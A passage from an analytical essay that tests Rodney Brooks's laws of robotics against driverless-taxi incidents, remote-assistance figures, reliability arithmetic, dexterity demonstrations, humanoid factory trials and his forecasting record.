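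California went further on 11 November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction-site incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. The halt in California was its second there that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

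The DMV acted on safety grounds, but the incidents also illustrate Brooks's second law, because road crews and police need to be able to close a road to every vehicle.

### A cart that anyone can move

Brooks's remedy is to let people nearby take control of the robot. Carter, the warehouse cart sold by his company, Robust.AI, has a handlebar so that a worker can move it out of the way without calling anyone. *Three Laws of Robot Design*, on the company's website, argues that a robot not designed for a human-robot team has little chance in a real workplace. Independent evidence for that claim would have to come from warehouses that have also tried other carts.

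The handlebar would suit hospitals, where a nurse could shove a delivery robot out of the way. It would work less well on a public street, because a taxi that any passer-by could redirect would be easy to steal or push into traffic. A driverless car has to obey a firefighter but ignore a prankster. Carter has an easier problem to solve because a warehouse admits mostly its own staff.

### Helpers the user can and cannot see

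In his second companion law of AI, Brooks refers to a person in the loop who makes up for a system's failures. He describes two versions of this role. In the first, the user knowingly helps, for example by picking out the useful results from a search engine or lifting a Roomba out of trouble. In the second, the company hides the role of the people it employs to help, so the system looks more autonomous than it is. He put San Francisco's driverless cars in this group, and wrote in 2024 that remote staff were helping them "every couple of minutes".

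For bystanders, the main difference between a stuck Roomba and a stalled driverless taxi is that the Roomba's owner is in the room, while the taxi's helper may be in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. That helper may also have other cars waiting for help.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these people are on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars driving over four million miles a week. Those figures make Brooks's rate of one request per car every two minutes look too high for 2026. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 an hour, so at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 1,200 cars are moving at once. At Brooks's rate, they would make 600 requests a minute, and each of the 70 staff would have to answer one every seven seconds.

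*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo defends calling its cars "fully autonomous" by saying that the onboard system does all the real-time driving, staff give advice only when the car requests it, and the car can reject that advice. Tesla, by contrast, lets remote staff drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. This teleoperation makes the car less autonomous, but it may clear the street sooner than waiting for a retrieval crew.

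The car does not always reject bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for advice may be better described as level 3 than level 4. Under the industry's standard scale, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over.

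Others care less about the word "autonomous". Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, wants people to talk about the partnership between humans and driverless cars as normal. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, is much more critical of Waymo, but he too thinks the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe enough together. "Autonomous" fairly describes how a Waymo steers and brakes, but not the whole service, which stalled in the blackout when too few people were available to answer.

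### Do such robots end up undeployed?

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, fits Brooks's prediction only in part. Its cars blocked San Francisco's streets and fire crews, and this loss of agency may have reduced goodwill toward the company, but it was not the main reason Cruise no longer runs taxis. Its downfall began in October 2023, when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

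Waymo is the better test, and so far the prediction has failed. Its cars have obstructed people for years, yet it now operates in 15 cities. Regulation has held Waymo back, but the freeway bar left its cars on city streets. A more accurate version of the law might be that robots that take away people's agency get regulated, and are withdrawn only if they break the rules badly enough.

Waymo also has a strong argument for staying. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, and crash counts don't include patients harmed by a delayed ambulance. Still, a few serious delays would not outweigh a benefit that large.

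That is a good reason to keep the cars, but it hardly excuses blocking ambulances. Waymo could answer its hotline faster and employ more remote staff without causing more crashes. Preventing crashes and keeping the road clear conflict mainly in cases like the dark junction, where a cautious car holds up everyone behind it while it waits for confirmation. Making the car cross more decisively clears the road but may slightly raise the risk of a collision.

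At present, mostly Waymo and the state set that balance. San Francisco cannot regulate driverless cars, although its crews have to clear them away. Smith calls local officials some of the best informed and "least empowered" people in the field. A federal lawmaker has proposed national standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). A San Francisco supervisor wants to charge companies when their cars impede an emergency response.

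Nicholson and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the state approve expansion in steps, according to each company's measured performance. The state could then consider both the safety benefit and fire crews' experience, but this depends on data that companies have been reluctant to release. Waymo claimed that even its count of stoppages in the blackout was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for refusing to disclose the number. California's new rules require companies to report when their cars become immobilised.

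## The third law: ten years from lab demonstration to reliable product

In his third law, Brooks claims that a robot technology needs ten or more years after a demonstration of its target task to reach 99.9% reliability at low cost, and that each further decade adds another nine to the reliability figure. The length of the delay, the reliability and cost reached by the end of it, and the later rate of improvement are separate claims, and any of them could be wrong while the others hold.

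Brooks defends only the delay, explaining that engineers need years to learn when a method fails and many more to build defences into the product so that the failure does not recur. He does not explain why the threshold is three nines, or why each later nine should take a decade.

### What a nine is worth

For a robot that attempts 800 tasks in a shift, the table shows how many failures to expect at each success rate, and how many consecutive trials the robot must complete without failing before its maker can claim that rate with 95% confidence. The probability that a robot with success rate p completes n trials without failing is pⁿ. For 99.9%, solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3,000.

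| Success rate | Failures per shift | Trials without failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 32 | 74 |
| 99% | 8 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.8 | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.08 | about 30,000 |

A robot that is 96% reliable needs someone to rescue it every 15 minutes. At 99.9%, it needs rescuing about once in an eight-hour shift, which a worker could probably fit around another job.

Jobs with several steps are harder. If a job has ten steps that fail independently, a 99.9% success rate on each step gives 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% for the whole job, or eight failures a shift. To reach 99.9% overall, the robot needs 99.99% on each step. These figures assume the robot cannot recover from a mistake. A robot that detects a dropped part and picks it up loses only a few seconds, but Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers such recovery the hardest thing to get right.

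Adding one nine of reliability per decade cuts the failure rate tenfold every ten years, so the rate halves about every three years (10 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3.0).

The trials cannot explain a ten-year delay, since 3,000 tasks take less than four shifts. The slow part is covering the variety of customers' sites, finding the cause of each failure, and testing again after every fix. A company with a thousand robots in the field will find rare failures much sooner than a laboratory with one. Technologies probably do not all gain nines of reliability at the same rate.

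### When the clock starts for driverless cars

Driverless cars are Brooks's main example of how slowly hardware develops. In his August 2026 essay on time scales, he recalls a 1987 talk in which Ernst Dickmanns showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Twenty years later, the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars run by the US military's research agency, persuaded people that such cars might be practical. In 2012, Brooks rode in one of Google's driverless cars onto Highway 101 and back to the office.

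One possible end date for the wait is 2024. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Benjie Holson, a roboticist who has worked with Brooks at Robust.AI, pointed out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

| Starting point | Years until 2024 |
|---|---|
| Dickmanns's freeway car, 1987 | 37 |
| DARPA Urban Challenge, 2007 | 17 |
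| Google's cars on public roads, 2009 | 15 |
| Brooks's ride, 2012 | 12 |

The law holds for all four, but none clearly demonstrates the target task of carrying a passenger through a city with nobody at the wheel. Google did that in Austin in 2015, when a blind man rode alone in one of its cars. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix five years later, in 2020. Brooks could reply that the Phoenix service was small and expensive, and that the law requires low cost. But then the dates of both the demonstration and the product are open to argument, and almost any history can be made to fit the law.

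Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune (November 2026). At that scale, three nines (99.9% reliability) would allow 500 failed rides a week, and four nines (99.99%) would allow 50. Whether Waymo achieves either depends on what counts as a failure. Brooks's most recent ride left him somewhere other than his house, after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. He would presumably count that as a failure, but it would not appear in crash statistics. Trips that a car completes after requesting advice from remote staff are also disputed.

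### A two-year exception

A product from Brooks's own company, Robust.AI, fits the third law poorly. In September 2025, he wrote that the company's warehouse robots used a wheeled drive that "did not exist at all or anywhere" two years earlier. Customers already had robots with this drive, so it reached them within two years instead of ten.

Brooks could reply that the drive recombined mature parts. In his talk that month, he listed how long each capability his company relied on had been ready: 20 years for path planning, more than 15 for physical interaction with people, and about 10 for fleet management. He also noted recent progress in drives that can move a robot in any direction without turning it first. But wheels and electric motors are old, and engineers already know most of the ways they fail.

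This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens the law. Humanoid makers also use familiar motors and cameras, and could call their robots recombinations too. The law would be more useful if Brooks specified beforehand how much of a product must be new for the ten years to apply. A narrower version might be that the wait is long when nobody yet knows how a technique fails. That would distinguish a new arrangement of wheels from a neural network controlling a hand.

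### Why Brooks thinks dexterity needs touch

Brooks's September 2025 argument against humanoids starts with three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each, engineers put the data into a suitable form, then trained a neural network on a huge number of examples. Speech systems divide sound into frequency bands, using methods developed to send voices over telephone lines. Image systems use a structure that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models break text into words and parts of words.

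Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks links to videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

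Figure and Tesla both announced they would train their humanoids on video of people doing tasks. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks carrying five cameras. Brooks thinks that video is the wrong data and that the robots are also learning the wrong thing. Most systems learn which movement to make in response to what their sensors detect at that moment, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

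Brooks then uses the third law to predict when humanoids will be profitable. Nobody has a solid laboratory demonstration of dexterity, so the ten years have not begun, and he concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity must be more than ten years away.

Readers raised two good objections under the essay. One mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking. Another reader recalled that sceptics had expected machines to need experience of the world before they could master language. Language models did so without it, which Brooks admits astonished him. But the same reader noted that the internet supplied the text, and no similar store of data exists for dexterity.

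Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher, also disagreed with the essay. Deccan Herald quotes him as saying that at least a dozen people had asked him whether he agreed with it. He gives no reasons in the quoted remark, so it is weaker evidence than what happened next to a list of household chores.

### Holson's household challenges

Brooks's essay drew on Holson for its account of what robot training lacked. The same month, Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set 15 challenges that he thought would require new techniques, from folding an inside-out T-shirt to peeling an orange. Entrants had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a robot working autonomously, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He guessed that robots were 3 to 10 years away from hanging up a dress shirt.

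Robots completed most of the list within months. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) showed the company's robots using a key, washing a greasy pan and getting through a self-closing door. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of training data, added to a model the company had already trained on many other robot tasks. A comparison model without that earlier robot training completed none of the tasks. The robots could not hang the shirt because their grippers were too wide for the sleeve, and they needed a tool to peel the orange. By April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled one without tools, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

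Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing under the knife, and the model infers the forces from these images. This is strong evidence against the claim that a robot needs a sense of touch for such tasks. It gives less support to Figure and Tesla's plan, because the training data came from people teleoperating the robots, not from video of people's own hands.

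These results fit the third law better than the argument about touch. The robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average, and Holson warned that a different table, sock or lighting might make them fail. He said each step toward handling more variety seems to take about ten times as much data. Even so, he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. If the December 2025 videos count as the demonstration, the law implies that a reliable product will arrive no earlier than the end of 2035, so a home robot that did these chores dependably in 2032 would refute it.

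Human-like hands lag behind simple grippers. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports results from July 2026 for a humanoid with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in and 32% at a dustpan task. Two-armed robots with grippers scored between 74% and 90% on a different set of tasks, including precise insertion. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it fits Brooks's forecast that many successful "humanoids" will have two-fingered grippers.

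### Humanoids at work

In January 2026, Brooks wrote that the companies whose chief executives were making the big promises had not shown their humanoids doing any practical work. Another company's humanoids had done some. The logistics company GXO had been paying to use Agility's Digit robots since 2024, and by Agility's count they had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes by November 2025. But moving totes takes little dexterity, and the total doesn't show how often the robots failed, how often people helped them, or whether the work was profitable.

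Brooks's older robots raise a different problem for his forecast. He counts Rethink's Sawyer as a humanoid, and one Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours when it shut down in late 2025. If its gripper had minimal dexterity, a customer may well have profited from a humanoid already. Brooks must have a more demanding standard in mind, but he doesn't define it.

The Mercedes-Benz trial is closer to the work humanoid makers are promising. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids used it on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They autonomously picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

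凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the line. The number of trials matters because if the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99.9%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%. The word "autonomously" also leaves unclear how often an engineer had to reset a robot. The trial was a proof of concept and does not yet show that using the robots would be profitable.

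DeepMind's other results show how quickly early gains can come. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93%, and success at taking down a hanging cup rose from 29% to 75%. If failures halved every three years, going from 96% to 99.9% would take 16 years. Robots are clearly improving faster than that at low success rates, but nobody yet knows whether they will slow down as they approach 99.9%, where Brooks expects the difficulty.

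### Brooks's record as a forecaster

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" (NET) a given year. Some also have a "by" date, and a few are marked "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

Events have generally come later than the industry promised, as Brooks expected. He tracks 20 predictions about driverless cars that executives and others made around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, which some people at the time thought was far too pessimistic. In 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

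Brooks's predictions have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. He expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and judged in January 2026 that he had been too optimistic. He also did not foresee how fast SpaceX would scale up its Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years. Any fair test of his view that hardware spreads slowly should include this 38% annual growth in very complicated hardware.

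There are good reasons to discount Brooks's scorecard. He grades his own predictions, and a "no earlier than" forecast comes true even if the event never happens. Choosing a later date makes it safer still. Brooks admits this about his Mars predictions, which he now considers wildly optimistic but expects to mark as "not wrong". He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate whether he was overconfident. His forecasts still carried some risk when he made them, because prominent people were promising the same things much sooner.

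His treatment of Waymo is harder to defend. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he had conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He declined to count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and passengers cannot always choose exactly where they get out. The second objection is fair, since his prediction specified arbitrary drop-off points. The first depends on what "driverless" meant in 2018, and a passenger with nobody in the front seat could fairly say the prediction failed.

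In his mid-2026 review, Brooks agreed to count services with remote staff when judging his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This makes the prediction easier to refute, but he relaxed the rule only where he still expected to be right.

His newest forecast on humanoids has the same weakness. He predicts that deployable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allows that it may improve markedly. A humanoid could earn its owner money for years and still have hands that are pathetic by that standard. The forecast that no humanoid will be deployed profitably within ten years is much better, because an audited profit could refute it.

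### Rare cases, and whether software escapes the delay

Brooks's third companion law of AI, about rare special cases, helps explain the long wait. Brooks contrasts chess with driving. In 1950, Claude Shannon outlined how a computer could play chess, and by the 1990s faster computers had beaten the world champion. Chess has fixed pieces and no surprises, so a program could search through possible moves by brute force. Roads have tumbleweeds, blizzards and loose sheets of styrofoam, which people handle using general knowledge that has little to do with driving.

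Some rare cases take a long time to find. Suppose an event happens once in 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, so it would encounter the event about every 25 weeks. A fleet a tenth of that size would wait almost five years. The delay therefore shrinks as a service grows, but a company needs some reliability before it can grow.

Brooks adds that the fixes are "AI-complete", meaning that each one needs a more capable AI than the system it repairs. But he also says that every odd event needs its own training unless the system has general capabilities, and AI models have gained much more general ability since he wrote that in 2024. If a car can work out what a sheet of styrofoam is and that it is safe to drive over, its makers do not need to have collected examples of styrofoam. It is still uncertain how much this speeds up real deployments, since the car also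 has to decide within a fraction of a second.

The robotics law covers "technologies for robots", and software has clearly moved faster. The key paper behind today's language models appeared in June 2017, ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and more than a billion people now use AI. They did not need new machines, and they can often tolerate mistakes that would stop a production line. A chatbot that gives one bad answer in 20 may still be useful to someone who can spot it. This supports Brooks's point that people compensate for AI's flaws, but the speed of adoption counts against his claim that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up.

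Businesses may take longer than individuals, because they have to change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, though they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. A hospital could have an excellent robot available and still spend years settling who is responsible for it, retraining staff and rewriting procedures.

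The counterargument is that AI now does research itself, so past delays are a poor guide. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Brooks allows 10 to 20 years for a new idea to reach a solid demonstration, and most of that time is spent on the kind of work these models are getting better at.

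AI researchers could shorten the third law's delay too, by designing better hands or using simulations to find failures before customers do. They would still need to test the results on real objects, but a fleet of 100 robots could run 3,000 trials in an afternoon. Certifying a walking robot to work beside people, or persuading a hospital to reorganise around one, would be harder to speed up. The delay will probably shrink first in places like warehouses, where one company controls the building and can change the work to suit the robot.
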